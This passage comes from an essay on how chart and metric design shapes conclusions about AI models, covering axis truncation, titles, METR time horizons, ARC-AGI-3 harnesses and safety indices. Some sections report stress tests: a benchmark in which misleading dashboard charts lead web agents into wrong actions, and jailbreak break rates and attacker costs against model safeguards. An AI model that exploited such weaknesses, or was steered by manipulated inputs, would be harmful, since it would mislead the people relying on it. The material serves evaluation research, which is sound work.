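The best evidence on specialists also comes from Yang and colleagues, who included PhD students. Truncation affected those in quantitative fields, though slightly less than humanities students when neither group had been warned. Graph literacy did not predict how strongly truncation affected people. In the water experiment, however, people who were more familiar with charts gave lower ratings, averaging 1.99 against 2.39 for the others. That comparison pooled all four groups, including the one that saw the full axis, so it may only mean that these people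 give small differences lower ratings on any chart.

PhD students in quantitative fields are probably the closest match to AI evaluators in any of these studies, but they were judging unfamiliar charts. An evaluator who has worked with a coding test for a year knows whether a 4-point gap is unusual. That knowledge might help more than general skill with graphs, and the experiments deliberately excluded it by using made-up or abstract data.

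### Titles

A chart's title can change what people conclude from it even when the axis is not misleading. Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2018), in *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics*, tested this with two charts that each contained evidence for both sides of a political argument. One showed that the United States had accepted more Syrian refugees than most of the other countries shown but the fewest relative to its population. The other showed that the US defense budget had risen in constant dollars but fallen as a share of the economy. For each chart, the researchers chose a title someone had written in an earlier part of the study, then adapted it into a second title emphasizing the opposite side.

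The study had 104 participants, broadly representative of the US population. Each saw both charts, one with a title that agreed with their existing opinion and one with a title that opposed it. After answering some factual questions, they wrote each chart's main message from memory. Of the 101 messages that favored one side, 77 favored the same side as the title. Another 97 messages favored neither side.

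About a third of the participants couldn't remember either title, though many had already given a title's content as the chart's main message. At least 80 percent rated the information as neutral, whether or not they agreed with the title, and many explained that the chart only presented statistics. Readers absorbed the emphasis without recognizing that someone had chosen it, which is close to what critics of neutral displays would predict.

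However, the titles had no significant effect on people's opinions about refugees or defense spending. People already had firm views on these subjects, so a chart about an unfamiliar AI test might affect their opinions more. The experiment had no group that saw the charts with a neutral title, so it can't show how many people would have come away with a one-sided message without a slanted title.

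In the earlier part of the study, 111 people wrote titles for the same two charts. When they were asked for a neutral title, 30 percent of the titles still favored one side. Some of these writers may not have tried very hard, but the result suggests that wanting to be neutral does not guarantee a neutral title.

Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2019) tested titles that fitted the chart badly, including some that contradicted it. More people noticed bias when the title contradicted the chart, but most still considered the chart impartial. The message people remembered also matched the title more often than the data. A heading may therefore mislead readers even when the correct figures are directly below it.

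Headings on trackers and release charts could work the same way. A chart of Mistral Large 4's four category scores could be titled "Strongest in knowledge work" or "Weakest in science". Both are true, but a reader who remembers only the first will have a different idea of the model than a reader who remembers only the second.

### Standard errors and standard deviations

Error bars, the thin lines around an average, can show either the standard deviation or the standard error. The standard deviation measures how much individual results vary. The standard error measures how uncertain the average is, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of results. Collecting four times as many results halves the standard error but does not make individual results more consistent.

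Suppose two models each attempt 400 tasks, and graders score every attempt out of 100. Model A averages 60 and model B averages 65, with a standard deviation of 15 for both. The standard error is 15 ÷ √400, or 0.75. Assuming that the scores follow a bell curve, a designer could draw either of these intervals:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 58.5 to 61.5 | 63.5 to 66.5 |
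| Range containing 95% of individual scores | 31 to 89 | 36 to 94 |

The models look clearly different in the first row and almost the same in the second, though both rows are correct. Model B almost certainly has the higher average, but if its scores are independent of model A's, it would do better on a randomly chosen task only about 59 percent of the time. A researcher comparing averages needs the first row, while a manager who wants to know what to expect from the next task needs the second.

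In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results* (2020), Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman showed participants the results of a treatment with either confidence intervals or intervals showing the range of individual outcomes. Participants who saw confidence intervals overestimated the treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it than those who saw the range of individual outcomes.

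Part of the explanation is that confidence intervals are short, so designers tend to zoom the axis in on them, which magnifies the gap between the averages. In a second experiment, putting the confidence intervals on a wider axis reduced people's errors, but showing the range of outcomes reduced them further. Captions that explain the intervals are therefore unlikely to make the two charts equivalent. The participants were lay readers making a single decision, and the experiments don't show how much an experienced statistician would confuse the two.

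AI trackers that publish intervals, such as Epoch AI, generally give the shorter kind, which describes uncertainty about a model's overall score. A reader could easily take these intervals to mean that the model performs consistently.

### Opposite conclusions from ordinary charts

Outside the laboratory, people choose which charts to look at and usually have opinions already. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Crystal Lee and colleagues observed online communities skeptical of masks and official advice. As *Data Visualization Influencers* (Dhawka and Lutz, 2026) describes that work, the skeptics made conventional charts from US federal and state data and used them to dispute mainstream accounts of the pandemic. Like their opponents, they cared about where data came from and whether it reflected the truth.

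This is awkward for anyone who hopes that accurate charts and public data will settle an argument. But it differs from a framing effect, since the skeptics may have reached their conclusions before making the charts. It shows that following the usual rules of chart design does not prevent people from drawing opposite conclusions. Two officials could likewise agree that an agent cheated in 4 percent of its test runs but disagree about whether that is alarming.

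Dhawka and Lutz studied a more openly partisan group, 17 accounts on the social network X that shared charts supporting right-wing political claims or interacted with accounts that did. They collected 20,000 posts from the first 100 days of Donald Trump's second term, found 1,427 charts and closely examined 252. About 46 percent gave no data source, and 31 percent used open data such as government statistics. The owners of eight accounts described academic backgrounds and used this expertise to make their charts more credible.

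Common techniques included choosing a convenient period and leaving out background information. For example, charts comparing immigration under Presidents Biden and Trump mostly left out how pandemic quarantine rules affected who could enter the country. Drawing these charts to scale would not fix that omission. A few of the academics used well-sourced charts to argue against popular claims in their own political circle, so people on both sides of some disputes used the same conventions.

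The researchers studied how people make and circulate charts but did not test how those charts affect readers. They could not check every chart, and they assumed all were partisan because of the accounts they came from. They chose right-leaning accounts and say that future work should examine other political groups. A chart that starts in a different year contains different data, so much of what they describe is data selection, which falls outside the strict definition of a framing effect.

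### Misleading charts and web agents

Software agents now read dashboards for people, and a misleading chart can affect what they do. For *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) built 140 pairs of tasks to measure this effect. In each task, an agent opened a website, looked at a chart on a dashboard and submitted a form with its decision, such as which region to prioritize or whether to escalate a case. The two tasks in each pair had the same instructions and options, but one had a misleading chart and the other a corrected one.

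Thirteen AI models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and two Chinese developers attempted every task. They completed an average of 77.4 percent of tasks with the corrected chart and 43.2 percent with the misleading one. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with misleading charts, at 54.3 percent. A high score with corrected charts did not guarantee resistance to misleading ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest with corrected charts, at 87.1 percent, but fell to 45 percent with misleading charts.

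In 689 cases, a model succeeded with the corrected chart and failed with the misleading one. Some of these failures could have occurred because models don't always do the same thing twice, but the published averages imply that the reverse happened in only 67 cases. In 616 of the 689 failures, or 89 percent, the model chose the wrong action that the chart's distortion favored.

A general warning about misleading charts helped only slightly. Average success with misleading charts among the six models that received it rose from 40.8 to 45.6 percent, compared with 76.4 percent for corrected charts. One agent also received more detailed instructions for checking chart evidence. It solved 20 misleading tasks it had previously failed, but failed 17 it had previously solved.

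Exact numbers may help agents more than warnings do. In one recorded run, Claude Opus 4.7 first selected groundwater, then listed surface water at 41.2 percent and groundwater at 29.8 percent, and corrected its choice before submitting. One run can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to give agents the underlying table when there is one.

These results measure something different from the experiments on people. The benchmark covers nine kinds of distortion, and Li and colleagues selected charts likely to cause a wrong action, so everyday dashboards would presumably mislead agents less often. The benchmark also has no human comparison and does not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. Still, a company that uses an agent to watch its dashboards can't assume the agent will read distorted charts correctly.

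### From lay readers to oversight staff

Truncation is the effect on human readers most likely to carry over to specialists. Several research groups have found it, one with a preregistered replication, and it appeared even in people with quantitative training. It is most relevant to release charts, which readers often see once and quickly. An evaluator seeing a new test for the first time has little experience to draw on, so a tall bar may impress them almost as much as it would anyone else.

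The evidence that titles affect readers comes from two studies by the same team, and both concern what people remember. Evaluators can keep the data open while they write reports, so they depend less on memory than the participants did. Reviewers of flagged cases may be more susceptible to such an effect. At Anthropic, for example, an automated system summarizes the flags before researchers see them. Such a summary is somewhat like a title, and if it emphasizes the wrong part of a long transcript, a busy reviewer might do the same.

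Work at a monitoring console differs most from the experiments because operators respond to alerts and see the same display every day. If the axis is fixed, they can learn what a normal line looks like, and it hardly matters whether the axis starts at zero. But many charting tools rescale the axis to fit the latest data. A rise in the alert rate from 1.0 to 1.2 percent could then look the same as a rise from 1 to 10 percent, and operators could not rely on the shape they had learned. The studies of truncation did not test people who had practice with the same display, so it is uncertain how well such practice protects against misreading.

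Display choices may have the most influence on the people with the most authority. A company's leaders, or officials deciding whether to restrict a model, often see one slide that someone else prepared. They know less about the test than the evaluators do, and in that respect they are more like the participants in these experiments.

Researchers could easily run an experiment on AI evaluators by showing two groups the same safety results, with the axis starting at zero for one group and just below the lowest score for the other. They could then ask each evaluator whether to approve the model's release. Ratings of how large a difference looks are useful, but a change in the release decision would matter much more.

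## Whether the facts settle how a model metric is drawn

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had two accurate scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals players have to discover by experimenting. ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists the model at 100 percent, from a run with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A bar drawn to scale for either score would have fidelity. If the facts about a model determined how to chart it, they would also have to determine which of these bars to draw.

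The earlier GPT-6 Astra had shown a similar split in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains why. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. ARC Prize thinks the standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the adapted one shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

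According to The Decoder, OpenAI had argued over the summer that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical setup. ARC Prize replied that a common setup keeps comparisons fair. More testing would not settle this dispute, because the two organizations agree about the results. A company that plans to run Astra with OpenAI's memory features needs the higher score, while a researcher studying how well models decide for themselves what to remember needs the lower one.

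The choice of harness can also change which model is ahead. In another November post, Mowshowitz gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79 percent on the standard setup, 8.7 points above GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's results table, presumably with an adapted setup, Fable 5.2 scores 97.72 percent, 2.28 points below Astra.

Some choices are mistakes, though. The same results table lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the setup. It has GPT-5.6 at 7.78 percent in July and GPT-6 at 99.95 percent in September, so a chart of the two would show a nearly thirteenfold improvement in two months. But only the July score came from the standard harness. With that harness for both models, the scores are 7.8 and 62.7 percent, an eightfold improvement. The first comparison changes the test conditions as well as the model, so it doesn't show how much the model improved. ARC Prize has said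 it will report both setups on its leaderboard and label them clearly, which would prevent the confusion.

The score on the standard harness also varies with reasoning effort. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels, and its standard scores ranged from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at maximum. With no reasoning it scored 35.2 percent, twice its low-effort score. A single bar for the best result leaves out that odd dip. On the adapted harness, all six scores were between 96.7 and 99.9 percent, so the effort level hardly mattered.

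A chart comparing human and model costs would depend on which human cost it used. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, and calculated that the electricity to run a tester's brain would cost about 0.067 cents per game. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second, and either could appear as "human cost" beside a model's bill. Wages are the right comparison for someone deciding whether to hire a person or use a model. A study of energy efficiency could use the cost of the brain's electricity, but it should then compare that with the cost of the model's electricity.

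How the score is labeled also matters. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the era of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, based on the 99.9 percent score. ARC Prize considers the result a major milestone but says that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

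### How METR calculates a time horizon

Choices like these also affect one of the best-known charts in AI, the time-horizon plot that METR first published in March 2025. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting it on X, often to suggest that AI models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed with a given probability. It does not describe how long the model itself works, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

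1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
2. It has each AI model attempt each task six times.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It does the same for 80 percent.

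Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula for METR's curve:

**ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)**

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time a human takes, in minutes. α reflects the model's general ability on these tasks, and β sets how much its odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length.

At the 50 percent horizon, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) equals 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. So log₂(*t*₅₀) = α ÷ β. At the 80 percent horizon, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) equals 4, whose natural logarithm is 1.386, so log₂(*t*₈₀) = (α − 1.386) ÷ β. Subtracting one equation from the other gives:

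**t₈₀ = t₅₀ ÷ 2^(1.386 ÷ β)**

If β is 1, the 80 percent horizon is about two-fifths of the 50 percent horizon. Real models can have much flatter curves. In February 2026, METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 and an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.37. One headline would credit the model with nearly two working days, and the other with about an hour. (METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that March, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives the longer horizon as about 12 hours.)

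Taken literally, the February curve would put the same model's 99 percent horizon at about 9 seconds. That number is close to meaningless because it depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because, it says, measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Here the evidence settles whether to show the figure, since the data do not support it, whatever the reader's purpose.

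The choice between 50 and 80 percent is different because METR can estimate both. If every model had the same slope, β, the formula would divide every 50 percent horizon by the same number. The whole plot would move down, but the ranking and the growth rate would stay the same. If the slopes differ, the ranking can change. Suppose model A has a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.5, while model B has a 50 percent horizon of 3 hours and a β of 1. At 80 percent, model B leads with a horizon of 69 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for model A.

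Someone who can easily check the work and discard the failures may well prefer model A, but someone who will use the output unchecked should prefer model B and would probably want a stricter cutoff than 80 percent. An official worried about misuse might care about a success rate well below 50 percent, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

Readers can also misunderstand what "50 percent" refers to. GPT-5's 50 percent time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who expected a 50 percent chance of success on each task would be wrong about most of them.

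### Linear axes, logarithmic axes and raw accuracy

The steady upward line in METR's famous plot depends on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would double 12 times in seven years, becoming 4,096 times as long.

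Suppose a designer draws this growth on a chart 10 centimeters tall. On a logarithmic axis, each doubling takes up about 8 millimeters and the points form a straight line. On a linear axis, the newest model is at 10 centimeters, the best model from seven months earlier is at 5, and the best from about three years earlier is at 3 millimeters. Progress looks steady on the logarithmic chart, while the linear chart seems to show years of almost no progress followed by a sudden jump.

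METR fits an exponential trend because, between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing and small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. These are good reasons to use a logarithmic axis to show whether the growth rate is changing, because any change would bend the line. They are less relevant to a manager who wants to know how many more hours of work a new model could take on.

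A third option is to plot the percentage of tasks each model completes instead of its time horizon. Suppose a test has tasks from 1 second to about 18 hours long, a range of 16 doublings, with the same number of tasks in each doubling. Three models complete 66, 70 and 75 percent of them. Each percentage point then equals 0.16 doublings, so the 4-point gap between the first two models corresponds to a horizon 1.6 times as long, and the 9-point gap between the first and third corresponds to one 2.7 times as long.

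| Way of drawing the same results | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Horizon on a linear axis, relative to the first model | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Height on a logarithmic axis that starts at 1 second | 66% | 70% | 75% |

The top and bottom rows are identical. On a test like this, METR's chart and a chart of plain accuracy would put the points in the same places, with different labels on the axis. Converting the score into hours and then comparing the hours directly makes the third model look nearly three times as good.

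METR's real horizons for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have about this spread. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes and Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes. The original paper lists o3 at about 110 minutes, which makes the ratio of the three 1 to 1.2 to 2.6. A forum post by tdko lists o3 at 90 minutes, which makes it 1 to 1.5 to 3.2.

Horizons do have one advantage over accuracy, in that they can track progress across several versions of a test, as long as the new tasks fit the old curve. If the test's designers added four more doublings of longer tasks and the third model failed them all, its accuracy would fall from 75 to 60 percent, but its horizon would stay the same.

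The choice of axis also affects how uncertain a result looks. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. On a linear axis, the part of the interval above the point estimate would be five times as long as the part below it. On a logarithmic axis it would be only 1.5 times as long, so the possibility of a much longer horizon would stand out less. The comparison between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 is probably more certain than either model's horizon on its own, because both attempted the same tasks and an unusually easy set would have helped both. The two models may therefore differ in ability even though GPT-5's horizon falls inside Opus 4.5's interval.

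### The November 2026 update

By 2026, few tasks could still measure the best models. METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and the original series ended with Claude Mythos in May. On November 20, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

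*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's update also includes tasks that need more judgment, on which models did worse. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, Newsroom America, 2026). A chart that showed only the time-horizon line would be accurate about software tasks with checkable answers but would omit the clearest evidence of what models still can't do.

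### What critics of the plot have tested

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "this model was a big leap" need a scale with equal steps, as Celsius has for temperature, and that no existing measure of AI capability provides one. This includes METR's scale, which uses hours of human work, because an extra hour need not represent a fixed amount of capability. On this view, a higher score is usually good evidence that one model is better than another but poor evidence of how much better.

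Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested a narrower version of this problem by asking whether equal steps on METR's axis correspond to equal steps in difficulty for AI models. They replaced METR's formula, which assumes this, with a curve that could bend. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they compared how well each version predicted results on tasks that had not been used to fit it. Both of their new statistical models scored better on all 12 measures than their baseline, which was a version of METR's approach.

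The bend was between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks were almost equally hard for AI models regardless of length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. This supports Lewis's suspicion about the size of the steps. It also shows that data can improve a scale, which counts against the view that all scales are equally arbitrary.

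The correction matters less for recent models. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They also calculated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it to human time, and the rescaled result almost exactly matched METR's plot. So the plot may show general ability on METR's tasks better than it shows human hours, which would make its axis label more questionable than its shape.

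Nguyen and Fithian note that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29 percent of tasks because it lacked valid human timings. Long tasks are a particular problem, and METR (2026) acknowledged that people had timed only 5 of the 31 in the suite it introduced in January. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for errors in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

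These two findings are compatible because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts a line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. If a similar error affected the November estimates, a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92, but the chart would still give nearly the right growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR recruited stronger people for harder tasks. If it did, the doubling time could also be wrong.

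Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the plot with developers' own data about how they use AI. At 80 percent success, estimates based on METR's scale were 33 times the horizon that OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times Google's. Naam derived these estimates from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR's own measurements of those models, so part of the gap could come from the conversion.

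The gap is also less of a contradiction than the title suggests. METR says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, that models do worse on messy tasks, and that horizons for all economically valuable tasks probably differ by several orders of magnitude. A factor of 33 or 41 is within that range. Naam's evidence is a strong argument against extending METR's line and calling the result "the length of job that AI can do", but it does not show that METR drew the line wrongly for the tasks it tested.

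### Break rates, dollars and a safety index

Measures of safeguards raise similar questions, but more is at stake if someone misreads them, because safeguards are meant to stop a model from helping with, for example, a chemical weapon. Three public trackers measured safeguards in 2026, each using a different kind of number.

Gray Swan reports the chance that a model's safeguards break in one attempt. For chemical misuse, the rate was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. In a bar chart of these rates, Gemini's bar would be about four times as tall as Astra's. A chart of how often the safeguards held would have bars at 98.6 and 94.3 percent, which would look almost the same. Both charts would start at zero and have a lie factor of 1.

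Few determined attackers would stop after one attempt. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon | How many times higher for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 13% | 44% | 3.4 |
| 50 | 51% | 95% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 76% | 99.7% | 1.3 |

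On these assumptions Gemini is more likely to break after any number of attempts, so the ranking is the same whichever row a designer uses, but the size of the difference changes. Both models look fairly safe after one attempt, though Gemini looks much less safe than the other, and neither looks safe after a hundred.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. If a model always broke on a few particular requests and never on the others, repeating one request a hundred times would work no better than trying it once. An attacker who learned from failures would do better than the table suggests. METR's results suggest some dependence. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if repeated runs were independent, an AI model would get the same result every time on about 60 percent of tasks, but it did so on 83 percent.

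Gray Swan's public competitions also show how much the unit of counting matters. In one set of results covering 26 models, 2.8 percent of attempts succeeded, counting each participant message as an attempt. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26 percent, succeeded at least once. A headline could use either percentage. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, so practically everyone would have succeeded if attempts had been independent and evenly spread. But skill probably varied a lot, and some people may have sent only a few messages.

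*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a July test in which the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured the safeguards of four models in dollars. For each model, FAR.AI estimated what an attacker using the same tools would have to spend to find a method that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The cost was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

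A dollar figure is easy to compare with an attacker's budget but hard to draw well. On a linear axis where $14,000 is 10 centimeters tall, Grok's bar would be less than half a millimeter, so the most dangerous result would be the hardest to see. On a logarithmic axis starting at $1, Grok's bar would be about two-fifths as tall as the others. That is easier to see, but readers could conclude that its safeguards are two-fifths as good.

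The $14,000 figure is also a minimum. If a plain bar ended there, readers would think FAR.AI had broken the two strongest models at that price. A bar with an open top or an arrow would be more accurate, whatever anyone uses the chart for. FAR.AI adds that the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find with its tools and are not market prices. If the figures include what an attacker pays to use the model, a developer that cut its prices would get a worse score without weakening its safeguards.

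Gray Swan counts a single break on a single request, while FAR.AI requires a method that works across most of a subject area. The two organizations also published their figures for different models. For both reasons, multiplying attempts by a price does not convert Gray Swan's rates into FAR.AI's dollars. Someone worried about a single leaked answer would look at Gray Swan's break rate, while FAR.AI's cost figure would suit someone worried about an attacker with a reusable method.

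### Weighing refusals against useful answers

A model could score perfectly on both of these measures by refusing every request. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a Safety Index on December 1, addresses this by measuring the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers. The harmless requests concern the same kinds of harm, so a model can't do well just by refusing anything that mentions poison. The index is a mean of the two rates, weighted toward refusals because of how serious the harms are.

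Two invented models show how much the weight can matter. Model A refuses 98 percent of harmful requests and answers 70 percent of harmless ones. Model B refuses 90 percent and answers 95 percent. If *w* is the weight on refusals and the index is an ordinary weighted average, the scores are:

- Model A: 98*w* + 70(1 − *w*) = 70 + 28*w*
- Model B: 90*w* + 95(1 − *w*) = 95 − 5*w*

The scores are equal when 33*w* = 25, so *w* is about 0.76. With a weight of 0.7, model B wins 91.5 to 89.6. With a weight of 0.8, model A wins 92.4 to 91.0. A harmonic mean, which penalizes a low score on either part more heavily, would move the crossover to about 0.81, so model B would win at 0.8 instead.

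The right weight, like an alert threshold, depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. No experiment on the two models can determine it, because their refusal rates are already known. Model A refuses 8 more of every 100 harmful requests, and model B answers 25 more of every 100 harmless ones. The models tie when refusing one more harmful request is worth as much as answering about three more harmless ones.

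That exchange rate applies only to a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Suppose a chemistry education service receives 100 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones on the same subjects. Model A would answer 2 of the harmful requests and refuse 3,000 of the harmless ones. Model B would answer 10 and refuse 500. Choosing model A would prevent 8 harmful answers but add 2,500 refusals, more than 300 for each harmful answer prevented. That may well be worth it if the answer could help someone make a chemical weapon. But the ratio might surprise someone who accepted a weight of 0.76 because "one for three" sounded reasonable.

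Artificial Analysis also had to choose which harms to include. It began with harms that nearly everyone condemns and left out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgment, such as bias, manipulation and ideological preference. It also left out data privacy, because context matters so much there. It plans to cover all these subjects later. Leaving them out makes each answer less controversial to mark, but it does not make the index neutral about what safety is. A model that manipulated its users could still score well. Like the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, the Safety Index has a name that covers more than its tests do.

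The test setup matters here, as it did for ARC-AGI-3. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, without separate safety filters, reasoning that a motivated attacker would use them this way. For a hospital that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filter, the published score would probably underestimate how many harmful requests the system would stop.

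### Which choices evidence can settle

People can test many display choices by making a reasonable change and checking whether the conclusion still holds. GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3 holds after a switch to the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 does not. METR's growth rate is more robust than its exact time horizons, so a designer who reports only the growth rate makes a better-supported claim than one who prints "40 hours" beside the newest point.

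Evidence can also show that one version of a metric is better than another, as Nguyen and Fithian's results did. The data still leave some choices open, but fewer than a designer might assume before running these checks.

Designers can't settle the cutoff for success, the number of attempts or the weight on refusals until someone says what the display is for. After that, facts can settle much of the rest. If a service blocks an account after ten suspicious attempts and an attacker can't easily open another, the ten-attempt figures are the relevant ones. If attackers can open new accounts freely, the hundred-attempt figures better reflect the risk. The designer of a monitoring console for one service can find out which case applies, but a public tracker has readers in both situations, so no single row of the table is right for all of them.

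## Whether it matters who publishes the display

The publisher of a display makes the choices that the evidence leaves open, and in AI the publisher is often the company that built the model. Critics of neutral visualization think this matters a great deal, because a plain chart with a source line looks as if nobody in particular made it, so readers may accept the maker's choices along with the numbers. Haraway, like D'Ignazio and Klein, would expect this to help people who already have power. The usual reply is that a correct number is correct whoever publishes it. For example, GPT-5 solved about 357 of the 477 coding problems that OpenAI gave it, and it would have solved the same number if Google had published the result.

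That reply works for numbers already published, but not for the choice of which numbers to publish or how to describe them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If Anthropic's estimate was right, its public sentence was true. But "less than two" could also mean 1.1, and only people who had seen the private version knew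 that it meant almost two.

### Rerunning developers' tests

When a developer publishes a test result for its own model, known as a first-party report, the simplest way to check it is to run the test again. Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, on one leading model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Difference needed for significance |
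|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 5.3 |

Epoch divided each difference by the standard error of its own score. At the usual 5 percent level, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, which gives the last column. None of the eight came close, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. (Mistral had not reported a GPQA score, so Epoch used an outside evaluator's figure that the company endorsed.)

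This is good evidence that developers did not grossly exaggerate. It is weaker evidence against mild exaggeration, since a published score for Opus 4.1 that was 6 points above Epoch's would have passed the significance test. Six of the developers' seven self-reported scores were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. That could easily be luck, since a fair coin comes up heads at least six times in seven about 6 percent of the time. But the significance test was probably too lenient, because much of a standard error of 2 or 3 points reflects how the score might change with different questions, and the developers and Epoch used the same ones. Comparing the answers question by question could detect smaller differences.

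Epoch notes that it covered only one test and one model per developer, so the results may not apply elsewhere. Rerunning a test also can't detect every kind of inflation. If GPQA questions had leaked into a model's training data, the developer and Epoch would get the same inflated score. And nobody can compare a rerun with a result the developer never published.

### Looking for missing results

Selective reporting is the practice of publishing flattering results and leaving out the rest. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested for it and found no statistically significant evidence. Their paper sets out the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which predicts the score of any model on any test:

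**score = σ(α × (C − D))**

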